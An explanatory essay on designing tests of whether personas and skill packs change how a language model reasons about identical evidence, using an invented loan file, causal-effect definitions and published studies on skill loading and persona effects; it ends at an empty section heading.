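# Whether personas and skill packs change how a language model reasons about the same evidence, and how to test it

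## What personas and skill packs are, and what counts as a change in reasoning

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of one. Each token depends on what the model learned in training and on its context window, the text the model can draw on at that moment. Developers who build products on these models steer them by putting standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of the window. The system prompt might set the language, rule out certain topics or describe the available tools. The user's message and any attached documents come after it.

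A persona is an instruction that assigns a model an identity, often in one line of the system prompt, such as "You are an experienced credit officer at a commercial bank." That line contains no method and no facts about banking, so any change in the model's behavior has to come from associations it learned in training. A skill pack is a reusable bundle of instructions for a role or task, and it may include procedures, criteria, examples, facts and scripts.

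Anyone who loads a credit-officer pack presumably wants the model to examine a company the way a credit officer would, checking different things in a different order and giving them different weight, rather than just using a banker's vocabulary. A test can settle whether that happens when the evidence stays the same, but only with fairly exact definitions of what goes into the model and what counts as a change.

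### How a skill pack reaches the model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Agent Skills format for skill packs in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Google Cloud's *Agent skills* lists Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and some of Google's own products among the tools that work with it.

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what it does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The author can write anything, in any layout, in the body below the header. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables.

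Skills are for agents, meaning language models that work in a loop with tools such as file access. An agent does not take in the whole folder at once. Staged loading (the specification's term is "progressive disclosure") works like this:

1. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, at a cost of about 100 tokens per skill.
2. When a task seems to match a description, the model opens that skill's SKILL.md and the full body enters the window. The specification recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens.
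3. The model opens further files in the folder only if the work calls for them.

LangChain's *SKILLS_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, from a toolkit for building agents, is written in ordinary English. It tells the model that only the skills' names and descriptions are visible so far, and instructs it to compare the user's task with the descriptions and then open the matching file.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how a model uses a skill for handling PDF documents. The context window starts with the system prompt, the skills' names and descriptions, and the user's request. The model uses a tool to read the skill's SKILL.md, then chooses to open a second file about filling in forms before beginning the task. The skill also includes a script that extracts a form's fields, which the model can run without loading either the script or the PDF into the window.

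During a test, an installed pack may go unloaded because the model decides whether to open it. Even then, its name and description are in the context window, and a skill named "credit-officer" with a suitable description is already close to a one-line persona. A persona in the system prompt comes before the evidence, whereas the body of a skill arrives after the user's message. If that message contains the documents, the model receives the evidence before the detailed role. A developer can avoid these issues by pasting the whole SKILL.md into the system prompt, which, as Google Cloud points out, loads all its instructions at every turn.

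### A loan file and two packs

Marlow Cartons, a company invented for illustration, makes cardboard packaging for online shops and wants to borrow $4 million over five years to buy a second production line. Its loan file contains an application letter, three years of accounts, a customer list, a valuation of the factory and a market study. Last year sales rose 30%, from $12 million to $15.6 million, but the cash the business brought in fell from $1.5 million to $1.2 million. Payments on the new loan, its only debt, would be $1 million a year. One customer buys 40% of its output. The factory, which the bank could seize if the company stopped paying, is worth $3 million.

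The model receives this file twice, each time with the same request to recommend whether the bank should lend. One run uses an invented credit-officer pack, and the other uses an invented growth-investor pack. For testing, a role pack has five parts, and these two packs differ in all five.

| Part | Credit-officer pack | Growth-investor pack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | "You are a credit officer at a commercial bank." | "You are an investor in fast-growing companies." |
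| Procedure | Start with cash flow, then collateral, then customers. Look at growth last. | Start with the market, then sales growth, then customers. Look at cash flow last. |
| Criteria | Ability to repay counts for 60%, collateral for 30%, growth for 10%. Cash flow should be at least 1.25 times loan payments. | Growth counts for 50%, size of the market for 30%, ability to repay for 20%. Sales should grow by at least 25% a year. |
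| Facts | A table of default rates by industry | A table of typical growth rates for packaging companies |
| Tools | A script that divides cash flow by loan payments | A script that projects sales five years ahead |

Collateral is the property that secures a loan, in this case the factory. Marlow's cash flow is 1.2 times its loan payments, which is just below the credit officer's minimum, but its growth is well above the investor's minimum.

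Real packs don't fit the table neatly. An author may write "first check that cash flow covers payments 1.25 times", which combines a step and a criterion, so a tester who wants to remove only one has to rewrite the sentence. Many packs also lack some of the parts, most often identity. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) classified the sections of 238 SKILL.md files from popular code repositories. Step-by-step instructions appeared in 49.2% of the files, rules in 39.1%, domain knowledge in 13.9% and a checklist for reviewing the result in 12.6%. Instructions that assign a persona appeared in 1.3%, or three files.

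*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counted components in a much larger set, 84,200 skills on GitHub. It found workflow instructions in 98.2%, some form of knowledge in 97.8% and scripts in only 14.6%. Different definitions probably explain most of why the two figures for knowledge differ so much. Hong and colleagues labeled whole sections by their headings, while Huang and colleagues counted any background guidance in the main file, as well as separate reference documents. Both collections come from code repositories, and packs written for a profession may well assign an identity more often. Still, a result about "skills" in general is mostly about procedures and guidance, and has little bearing on what a role does by itself.

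### Reasoning structure, and three things easily mistaken for it

Reasoning structure means which questions the model addresses, in what order, and which criteria it applies, with what weight. The criteria and their weights make up the rubric. The model may state the rubric outright, or a tester may have to infer it from a series of judgments. The model can also address a question without stating it. If it opens the customer list and works out the largest customer's share, it is addressing how far Marlow depends on one buyer.

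A tester can look for the questions, order and rubric in the trace, which is the record of a run with its written reasoning, questions, tool calls and answer. The definition deliberately covers only what an outsider can observe, not the computation inside the network. Written reasoning can misdescribe what drove an answer.

Readers can easily mistake a change in tone for a change in reasoning, because they notice tone first. Suppose the model writes of "money at risk" without a persona, and of "exposure" and "downside protection" under the credit-officer persona. If, in both runs, it checks cash flow, collateral, customers and growth in that order, weighs them the same way and recommends refusal, only its tone has changed.

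Accuracy can also change while the line of inquiry stays the same. Two runs might both start by comparing cash flow with loan payments and give the result the same weight. One uses last year's $1.2 million and gets a ratio of 1.2. The other uses the previous year's $1.5 million by mistake and gets 1.5. Both still recommend refusal, because the factory is worth less than the loan and the borrower depends too much on one customer. A score for correct answers, which many published comparisons report, detects errors like this one but can miss a change of approach that leads to the same answer.

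The final verdict is trickier. Two runs might ask the same things in the same order, apply the same weights and both give Marlow 62 points out of 100, and yet one recommends the loan because it treats 60 as enough while the other holds out for 65. The verdict has flipped and the rubric has not, since only the bar for saying yes has shifted. (In a case this close to the line, chance variation between runs could flip it too.)

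Reasoning can also change while the verdict stays the same. This case matters more, because a test that records only verdicts will miss it. In the credit-officer run, the model rejects the loan because cash flow is less than 1.25 times the payments. In the growth-investor run, it starts with the market, gives half the weight to growth, finds that the growth depends on a single customer, and also rejects the loan. The two runs differ in which questions the model considers, in what order, and how much weight it gives each.

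Something similar happens with people. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of one child abuse case and randomly assigned each of them to work for the defense, for the accessory prosecution (a party that joins the case on the prosecution's side) or for the court. Ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants on the defense side put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the statement than those on the prosecution side did. Comparing only the ratings would not have revealed this difference. The researchers had first planned for 206 participants, so the study could have missed a small shift in the ratings.

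### The same question in people

Psychologists studied whether a role changes how someone reads the same evidence long before language models existed. Dearborn and Simon (1958) had 23 managers read a case about a steel company and pick the problem that a new president should deal with first. According to *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter in a book on decision-making, 83% of the sales executives (five of six) put sales first, against 29% of the others. These were the managers' real jobs, so the result cannot separate the effect of a role from that of years of experience in it. Later studiesLater work also disagreed about how narrow managers are. Walsh's *Selectivity and selective perception* did not find them so narrow, and *The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) traced the disagreement to experimental procedure, since managers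 took a broader view when encouraged to name more problems. Asking only for the most important problem may make any reader seem narrower than they are.

Anderson and Pichert (1977), in *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, the report behind their 1978 article, assigned 39 students the role of burglar or home buyer and had them read a story about two boys in a house. The students wrote down what they remembered, then half switched roles and all of them tried again. Those who switched recalled a further 7.1% of the details that mattered to the new role, such as a leaky roof for the buyer. Those who kept their role recalled 2.9% less of the details that did not matter to it. The new role helped students recall details they had read but left out the first time. Baillet and Keenan (1986), in *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall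 of text*, found the same effect right after reading but not a week later. That limit need not apply to a model that still has the whole file in its context window.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment closest to a persona test. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk instruments, and led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Assigning the side was essential because lawyers in real trials seek out experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, although the Association's *Forensic Experts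 May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* adds that not every expert showed the bias. The instruments fixed the criteria in advance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a role changes how people score against a rubric than that it changes the rubric itself. Otzipka and Volbert note that the effect was clearer on the less standardized instrument, which is a reason to look for persona effects first where the criteria leave room for judgment.

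## Deciding which effect the test should measure

Someone who asks "Does the credit-officer pack change how the model reasons?" may want to know whether installing the pack makes any difference, whether the model's reading it does, whether it leads the model to read different documents, or whether it makes the model weigh the same documents differently. A pack can have some of these effects without the others.

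Kassis (2026) faced a similar problem in *mimeo* with files that describe a named expert. Such a file might supply material the model doesn't remember, make its answers recognizable as that expert's, or change what it decides, and Kassis tested each effect separately. The files clearly supplied material, and on short open questions judges could usually tell which of four experts the model had been given. The tests didn't settle whether the files changed decisions, because the model already found at least 95% of the problems planted in a set of engineering tasks without any file, which left almost no room for improvement.

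### The average effect

Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews how researchers test tools and skills for agents, and gives a definition that works for reasoning as well as for task success. It starts from the outcome of a single run, Y, which can be anything the tester decides to record. Suppose Y is 1 if the model asks what happens should Marlow's new production line start late, and 0 if it doesn't. (Neither of the two invented packs mentions delays.) Runs of the same case vary, so the definition compares expected outcomes:

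τ(A, B) = E[ μ(A, x) − μ(B, x) ]

A and B are two configurations, such as the same model with and without the pack, and x is a case, such as Marlow's loan file. μ(A, x) is the expected outcome for that case under A, or the average of Y over a very large number of runs. E is the mean over all cases of interest. The result, τ, is the average effect of using A instead of B.

If the model asks about a delay in 70% of runs on Marlow's file with the pack and in 50% without it, the difference for Marlow is 20 percentage points. If the rate for a second company is 40% either way, its difference is 0, and the average difference across the two companies is 10 percentage points.

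An average can hide changes in opposite directions, but Zhang shows that counting the cases that changed can also be badly misleading. Suppose the pack has no effect, and the model asks about delays in half of its runs with or without it. A tester who runs every file three times under each configuration will still find that the model asks about delays less often with the pack for about 34% of the files, and more often for another 34%. Adding files makes these percentages steadier but doesn't reduce them. To estimate how many files the pack affected, the tester needs a range of uncertainty for each file, or a statistical model of how the effect varies between files.

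### Where to measure, and what to fix beforehand

Zhang distinguishes five levels at which a test can measure a skill:

- **Exposure:** which skills the model can see, for example as names and descriptions in the system prompt.
- **Retrieval:** which skills a search system ranks highly for the request. With only two packs installed and no search step, this level drops out.
- **Activation:** whether the skill's full text enters the context window.
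- **Use:** whether the model follows what it has read.
- **Outcome:** whether the task succeeds, and at what cost, delay and risk.

Reasoning structure has no separate level here. Checking that the model followed the pack's instruction to look at cash flow first measures whether the model used the pack. Any wider change in the model's questions or criteria has to be treated as an outcome, in place of task success.

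The levels don't form a strict chain either, because a skill's name and description in the system prompt can affect a model that never opens the skill. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on questions about US Treasury documents. It found 81 instances in which an agent answered correctly without skills but failed with them. In 14 of these, the agent had not opened any skill, and Tank and Nama attributed the failures to the descriptions. They ran each condition only once per question, so chance may account for some of the 14. To check more directly, Zhang recommends a third configuration in which the model sees the name and description but cannot open the rest of the skill.

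Zhang also describes any design by six choices, or axes. For the loan test they might look like this:

| Axis | What the tester decides | A possible choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment contrast | What differs between the configurations | Credit-officer pack or growth-investor pack |
| Target population | Which cases the average covers | Loan files from small manufacturers |
| Outcome | What to record in each run | Whether the model asks about a delay |
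| Budget constraint | Whether to cap tokens or steps | The same number of steps for reading the loan file |
| Summary measure | How to turn runs into one number | Difference between the two average rates |
| Identification assumptions | What must hold for that number to be an effect of the pack | Nothing else differs, and every run counts |

A limit on the agent's steps can affect the result, and is easy to overlook. An agent limited to ten steps that uses one to open a pack has nine left for the loan file, and may ask fewer questions for that reason alone. Zhang counts this as part of the pack's effect if the test is meant to decide whether to install the pack, but it confounds a test of how the pack changes the model's reasoning.

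### Making a pack available or forcing it to load

A tester can install the pack and let the model decide whether to open it, or put the pack's full text in the context window on every run. The first design measures the effect of making the pack available, so it includes runs in which the model doesn't open it.

Agents can leave the skills unopened in many runs. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 tasks along with skills suited to each, without telling them which skills to use. Across 18 combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its files and tools), agents opened at least one of the task's skills in 46.4% to 99.2% of runs. The harness mattered a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90.4% of runs in Google's own command-line tool and in 54.0% in another harness, OpenHands.

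Loading rates can be far lower. Kassis's agent opened the expert file in 5 of 16 runs when it could choose whether to do so. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), an agent that wasn't told to load skills opened the starting skill in none of 75 runs on one benchmark and 21 of 120 on another, depending largely on the skill's description. Installing many other skills lowers the rate further. According to *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), when those skills are irrelevant, agents mostly fail to load the relevant one and only rarely load a close substitute.

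In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 runs on this question but report no results yet. They usefully define a skill as invoked when a tool call returns at least part of its SKILL.md file, whatever the model then writes about it. They also point out that if a job needs four skills and the agent opens each independently with a probability of 0.6, it opens all four only about 13% of the time. In one planned experiment, they will install a skill for running a project's tests and count how often the agent runs the tests unasked, whether or not it opened the skill.

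*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs directly on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% when told to load all the skills written for the task and 51.2% when left to choose, against about 35% with no skills. When left to choose, it loaded the full set in only 49% of runs. Kimi K2.5 passed about the same share when told to load the skills (38.5%) as when left to choose (38.9%), though it already loaded at least one skill in 86% of the runs where it chose. The two designs can therefore give different results, although these success rates don't show how reasoning changed.

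A bank deciding whether to install a pack for its staff should measure the effect of making the pack available. Forced loading is the better design for testing how the pack's contents change reasoning, because a weak effect under availability may only mean that the model seldom opened the pack. Suppose that reading the pack raises the rate of delay questions by 40 points. If the model opens the pack in a random half of its runs, and the pack's description has no effect in the other half, making the pack available raises the rate by only 20 points.

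*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) forced its skills to load by pasting them into the system prompt, so that the rules would be present on every task. Telling the model to open the pack also works, but it adds an instruction and puts the pack at a different point in the context window. Both configurations should use the same method.

### Why the runs that opened the pack mislead

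When a model opens the pack in only some runs, comparing those runs with the rest can produce a large effect even if the pack does nothing.

Suppose there are 100 loan files. In 40 of them, the application letter mentions a tight building schedule, and the model asks about delays in 90% of runs on these files, with or without the pack. On the other 60 files, it asks about them in 30% of runs. Mentioning the risk also makes the credit-officer pack look relevant, so the model opens it more often for those 40 files.

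| | Tight schedule | Other files | Share of runs asking about delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model opened the pack | 30 files | 10 files | (27 + 3) / 40 = 75% |
| Model left it closed | 10 files | 50 files | (9 + 15) / 60 = 40% |

The pack seems to add 35 points, all of which come from the kind of file that led the model to open it.

Running the same 40 files again without the pack would reveal this, because the rate would still be 75%. Pairing runs this way can change real results just as much. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) ran each task once with a searchable library of skills and once without. On one set of math problems, when the library was available, Llama-3.3-70B scored 14.2 points higher on problems where it retrieved a skill than on problems where it didn't. But on the problems where it retrieved one, it scored 39.4 points lower than it did on the same problems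 without the library.

Pairing removes only part of the problem, as another of Zhang's counterexamples shows. In the Marlow version, the pack again does nothing. In half of all runs, the model happens to notice early that the project is risky, so it opens the pack and asks about delays. In the other half, it does none of these things. The question therefore appears in every run where the model opened the pack, compared with 50% of separate runs where the pack wasn't installed. This is an apparent effect of 50 points on a single file, so differences between files can't explain it. The runs where the model left the pack closed show an equally false drop of 50 points. Only the average over all runs gives the correct effect, which is zero.

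Giving both runs the same random seed might cancel this error, but this isn't reliable when the two prompts differ. Cho and Park say that their paired figure is not an unbiased causal effect, because the agent selects the tasks that enter it. The same caution applies to SkillsBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands passed 52.8% of all runs with skills available and 68.7% of those in which it opened one. The higher figure doesn't show how often the model would pass if it always opened them.

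### The total effect and the effect with evidence fixed

Even a pack that loads every time can change what the model reads, how the model interprets it, or both.

Suppose Marlow's market study mentions that makers of packaging machines are delivering months late, and the model has to open each document itself. Under the growth-investor pack, which starts with the market, it opens the study in 90% of runs. Under the credit-officer pack, which leaves growth until last, it opens the study in 40%. With either pack, the model asks about a delay in 80% of the runs where it has read the study and 10% of the runs where it hasn't. Overall, it asks in 73% of growth-investor runs and 38% of credit-officer runs. If the tester instead pastes the entire loan file into the context window, both rates become 80% and the 35-point gap disappears.

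The 35 points are the total effect, which includes the effect of any difference in what the model reads under each configuration. The zero is the effect when the model has read the same documents under both. If e is those documents, this fixed-evidence effect is the average of μ(A, x, e) − μ(B, x, e).

Tank and Nama's results suggest that the difference matters in practice. They judged that in 59 of their 81 failures, the agent had opened a skill and then used the wrong input, such as the wrong table or definition, on a question it had read correctly without skills. The exact share is uncertain because they labeled the failures from traces, without an experiment that held the reading constant.

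The total effect is the right target for a bank that wants to know how its agent will behave once the pack is installed, because the agent will also choose what to read then. To support a claim that a role changes how a model reasons about the same evidence, the test has to measure the fixed-evidence effect. This requires the model to read the same files in both configurations, which identical folders don't guarantee because it may open different files. Facts inside the pack are also evidence, so the credit-officer pack's table of default rates has to go to both configurations or to neither.

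When the evidence is fixed and already in the model's window, the tester can't see which documents the model would choose to open, and has to look for the questions it raises in its writing instead. Running both designs is often worthwhile. A large total effect alongside a small fixed-evidence effect would suggest that the pack affects which documents the model reads.

### Changes the pack orders and changes it does not

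The credit-officer pack includes an instruction to start with cash flow. When the model does so, the change is prescribed. The model has followed an instruction, and the tester has learned little about whether it now approaches a loan as a credit officer would. When the model asks what happens if the new line starts late, the change is unprescribed, because the pack contains nothing about delays.

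Published scores often combine the two. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, scored agents at NVIDIA with and without a skill, on six measures that run from 0 to 1. Some measures give the agent credit for opening the skill's SKILL.md file and following the expected workflow, which an agent without the skill can hardly do. Across 947 paired cases, the skills raised the average of all six measures by 0.2134, while the gain on the two measures that scored only results was 0.1799. The difference is modest, but in a test of reasoning it could be most of the effect, because many packs dictate the order of questions.

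In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues rejected skills that gave away a task's solution, because a test with such skills would measure only whether the agent follows instructions. A test of reasoning can't reject every pack that contains a procedure, but it can separate what the procedure covers from what it doesn't.

Before the first run, someone should go through the pack line by line and mark each planned measurement as prescribed or unprescribed. Some will be hard to classify. For example, the credit-officer pack includes an instruction to look at customers but none to calculate the largest one's share, so a model that calculates it might be following the pack or going beyond it. Counting doubtful items as prescribed is the safer mistake, because it makes a claim of wider change harder to support. The remaining items need baseline rates that leave room for change. If questions about delays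 appear in 95% of runs without any pack, this measurement can't show much of an increase, which was the problem with Kassis's engineering tasks.

Unprescribed changes can also be omissions. Tank and Nama describe procedures that displace checks the agent would otherwise have made on its own answer, though they saw this in only 3 of the 81 failures, each time together with a misread input. A tester who records only new questions would miss these omissions.

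A fair objection is that following a procedure is itself a change in reasoning. A trainee who learns from the bank's manual to check cash flow before growth does reason differently from before, even if the manual prescribed it. The definition of reasoning structure also covers questions, order and criteria wherever they come from. I see no good answer to this objection as a point about definitions, and a tester can accept it, provided they state which kind of change they are claiming.

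If any change counts, the tester has to show that the model does what the pack says more than it would without the pack. The model may not follow the pack. When Cho and Park examined runs that went wrong after retrieving a skill, they most often found no clear sign of the skill in the answer. A useful comparison is a single line that says "check cash flow first, then collateral, then customers." If that line has the same effect, the rest of the pack has added nothing to the order of questions.

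A claim that the model has taken on a credit officer's approach requires the change to appear on points the skill pack doesn't prescribe, and preferably also in cases the pack's procedure doesn't fit. For example, a new company may have no cash flow to divide by its loan payments. The model might report that the ratio is unavailable and move on to collateral, or it might look for other signs that the company can repay, such as signed orders. Only the second response suggests that the model has applied the repayment criterion to a case the pack's author didn't foresee.

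### A claim that could fail

With these choices made, a tester can write the claim down before running anything:

> Using [pack A] instead of [pack B], both loaded by [route], [raises or lowers] how often [model and version] [does something neither pack prescribes] on [kind of case] by at least [amount], when [what is done to fix the evidence, or "the model chooses its own reading"]. The claim fails if [result].

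For the loan test, it could read:

> For one fixed version of the model and loan files from small manufacturers, using the credit-officer pack instead of the growth-investor pack raises by at least 15 percentage points the share of runs that include the question of what happens if the project is late. Both packs are pasted into the system prompt, and every run has the whole loan file and the same reference facts in its context window. The claim fails if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely below 15 points.

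A confidence interval is the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole interval lies above 15 points, the results support the claim. If it includes 15, the results are inconclusive, and the tester needs more files or runs.

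## Keeping the evidence identical

A pack can change what the model reads in several ways, even when every run gets an identical copy of Marlow's loan file. To hold the evidence fixed, the tester has to prevent each of these changes and keep records showing that none occurred.

### How a pack changes the evidence

Personas and skill packs can most obviously change the evidence by changing what the model searches for. Under the credit-officer pack, a model might search a document store for "repayment" and "collateral", and under the growth-investor pack for "market" and "demand". *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on company filings. When the search query included a risk manager's persona, 22.3% of the returned passages came from the section on risk factors, compared with 13.3% for a momentum trader's persona.

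An early difference may also grow, because agents build new queries partly from what they have already found. Ning and Martins (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analyzed 14.4 million search requests from agents. On average, 54% of the new terms in a query had appeared in earlier results from the same session. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found that queries draw more on earlier results as a search goes on.

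Agents given the same folder can open different files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents. These files resemble skill packs but load every time. Agents given one searched more, read more files and ran more tests. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) found that skills significantly changed the written reasoning, or the mix of actions such as reading and searching, in six of seven agent configurations.

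The pack's layout also affects how many of its resources an agent uses. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote the skills for 82 tasks both as one self-contained file and as a short file pointing to others, with the same knowledge in each version. Agents used an average of 1.18 of the skill's resources per run with the self-contained file and 3.85 with the short file.

Packs can also add new facts, either in written reference material, like the credit-officer pack's table of default rates, or during the run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an author can put a shell command inside SKILL.md. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the software runs the command and inserts its output into the text before the model sees the skill. A command that fetches today's interest rates would add facts that aren't in the loan file, and those rates might be different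 the next day. Scripts can also add figures. If the growth-investor pack's script extends Marlow's 30% growth for five years, it reports sales of about $58 million, a figure that isn't in the file.

Finally, a long pack can push evidence out of the context window. When a conversation nears the limit, many agents compact it, usually by replacing the earlier part with a summary. Suppose an agent does this at 160,000 tokens and is given a 150,000-token loan file. With a 5,000-token pack the model reads the whole file, but with a 15,000-token pack it works from a summary.

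In Claude Code, more of the pack than of the evidence may survive compaction. The software restores the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 in total. But it re-reads at most five of the files the model has used, and Anthropic notes that for a file longer than 5,000 tokens it restores only the path, not the contents. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another method, which clears the oldest tool results first. The model then loses the documents it opened first, so a pack that sets the order of work also determines which documents are lost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes similar options in testing software, so the tester has to check that software's settings as well as the agent's.

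### Pinning the evidence and checking that it worked

Marlow's file has only five documents, so the simplest fix is to paste them all into the context window in a fixed order and switch off the agent's tools, though larger cases need more care.

| What changes the evidence | Remedy | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different search queries | Run one neutral search per case and give every configuration the same passages | The lists of passage identifiers match exactly |
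| Different files opened | Put the documents in the window and remove file access | The log contains no file reads |
| Facts in the pack | Give them to both configurations or to neither | A line-by-line comparison of the two requests finds only the intended differences |
| Scripts that compute figures | Run them beforehand and give the results to both configurations or to neither | The log contains no script runs |
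| A long pack | Keep the longest configuration well below the limit and turn off compaction | The evidence is still complete in the last request of the run |

Hashes make these checks quick. A hash is a short value computed from the bytes of a text, and in practice changing even one character changes the hash. The tester should hash the evidence as it appears in the request that reaches the model, because the harness may shorten or rearrange it before sending it. If a run has several requests, the tester should hash the evidence in each one, because compaction may happen late in the run.

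Disconnecting the network prevents the model from finding outside facts, but it may also keep skills that fetch live data out of the test, because a Claude Code skill doesn't load if a command inside it fails. Claude Code has a setting that disables these commands, but it replaces each one with a notice that the configuration without the skill won't contain. It is safer to run the commands once, save the output and treat it like any other reference fact.

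Some settings in a skill's header can spoil the comparison even when the documents stay the same. One setting switches the model, and another changes the model's reasoning effort. A third runs the skill in a separate agent that has no access to the earlier conversation, including any loan file the user pasted there. The tester should remove these settings or match them across configurations.

The evidence also has to appear in the same place in each request. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models adopted a suggested answer for 24.2% of questions when it came in the user's message, and for 14.5% when it came in the assistant's turn. The size of the gap depended on which models were compared, and the result may not apply to evidence such as a loan file, since the study tested hints. A hash of the documents wouldn't reveal a difference in placement, so the tester should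 compare the whole requests too.

### Recording and replaying tool responses

If the model has to use tools, perhaps because the tester wants to see what it looks up, the tester can record each tool's responses and replay them in later runs. The same request then gets the same response even if a website or database has changed.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that does this for debugging. The system saves the input and output of each model or tool call an agent makes, and can later return the saved output instead of making the call. It returns each tool's saved outputs in the order they were recorded. It stops if the number of calls differs from the recording, but it doesn't detect a change of order that leaves the number the same.

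That would be a serious problem when comparing packs. If the recording comes from a credit-officer run that opened the accounts first, a growth-investor run that requests the market study first will get the accounts instead. The tester should therefore store each response under the tool's name and the exact request, and stop the run if the model makes a request that isn't in the store. Chawla and Koul also point out that any call the developer forgot to mark still runs live.

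Two runs can produce the same text while the stored data behind it differs. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email and other apps, using containers with no network access and read-only inputs. Only 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test result, but 68 did when they also reset the random number generator before each step. Most of the mismatches differed only in the expiry text of login tokens. But in four cases, the output and test result matched while the stored data differed. A tool that reads such data later could return something different, so the tester should start every run from a fresh copy of any database and compare the copies afterwards.

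Replay fixes how the tools respond, but the model can still make different calls under each pack. The log should therefore keep the sequence of calls as well as the responses. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) treats this sequence as something to compare separately.

### The finance study

The study by Asaad and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to separate a role's effect on what a model reads from its effect on how the model interprets it. They had twelve models from five families read 3,575 annual and quarterly reports, covering 2013 to 2024, from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. All twelve models are older or smaller than the strongest ones now available.

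For each filing, a search picked the eight most relevant passages, each about 400 tokens long. The model then gave two scores between −1 (pessimistic) and +1 (optimistic). The evidence score was meant to be a neutral reading, and the system prompt included an instruction that it must not depend on the user. The personalized score could adapt to the role or the user.

There were nine investor personas, among them a short seller (who bets on falling share prices), a long-only investor (who only buys shares), a risk manager and a credit analyst. A neutral analyst served as the baseline. The study compared three conditions:

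- **Persona-driven retrieval:** the persona was in both the search query and the prompt, so it could affect which passages the model received and how the model read them.
- **Neutral pinned retrieval:** one neutral query per filing picked the passages, and every persona received the same ones.
- **User profile:** the model received those same passages as a neutral analyst, and the prompt described the user as having the investor's mindset.

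Asaad and colleagues checked the pinning by comparing passage identifiers. They measured overlap as the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct passages. The overlap was exactly 1 with pinned retrieval and typically about 0.66 with persona-driven retrieval.

For each model, condition and type of score, they then fitted this regression:

s(i, p) = α(i) + β(p) + ε(i, p)

Here s(i, p) is the score for filing i under persona p, α(i) is a baseline for that filing, β(p) is the persona's effect, and ε(i, p) is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. Every filing has a score under every persona, so β(p) is the average difference between the persona's score and the neutral analyst's score on the same filing.

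The decomposition uses the evidence score and ignores the direction of each effect. With β_free for persona-driven retrieval, β_pinned for pinned retrieval and γ for the matching user profile, it is:

|β_free| = (|β_free| − |β_pinned|) + (|β_pinned| − |γ|) + |γ|

The first term, which Asaad and colleagues call evidence selection, is the part that disappears when the passages are the same. The second is the part that disappears when the mindset describes the user instead of the model. The last part remains after both changes.

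DeepSeek-V3.1's results show how this works. The table gives the size of each effect for the four personas in the study's headline figures. (ESG investors look at environmental, social and governance issues.)

| Persona | Persona-driven retrieval | Pinned retrieval | User profile | Share kept after pinning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short seller | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.045 | 85% |
| Risk manager | 0.30 | 0.266 | 0.058 | 89% |
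| Long-only investor | 0.20 | 0.136 | 0.013 | 68% |
| ESG investor | 0.07 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 63% |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.032 | 76% |

For the short seller, pinning reduces the effect by 0.035, from 0.23 to 0.195, and the change from role to profile reduces it by another 0.150, to 0.045. Averaged over the four personas, pinning removes 0.040 (about 20% of the original effect), the change from role to profile removes 0.129 (about 64%), and 0.032 (about 16%) remains.

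The 76% in the bottom row is the average of the four percentages above it, so the ESG investor's small effect counts as much as the risk manager's large one. Dividing the average effects instead (0.160 by 0.20) gives 80%.

Across all twelve models, an average of 69% of the role effect remained when the evidence was identical, with a range of 44% to 89%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the nine personas' scores on a filing fell by only 25%, from 0.594 to 0.443. So a substantial part of the effect didn't come from the models receiving different passages.

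### How far the 69% can be trusted

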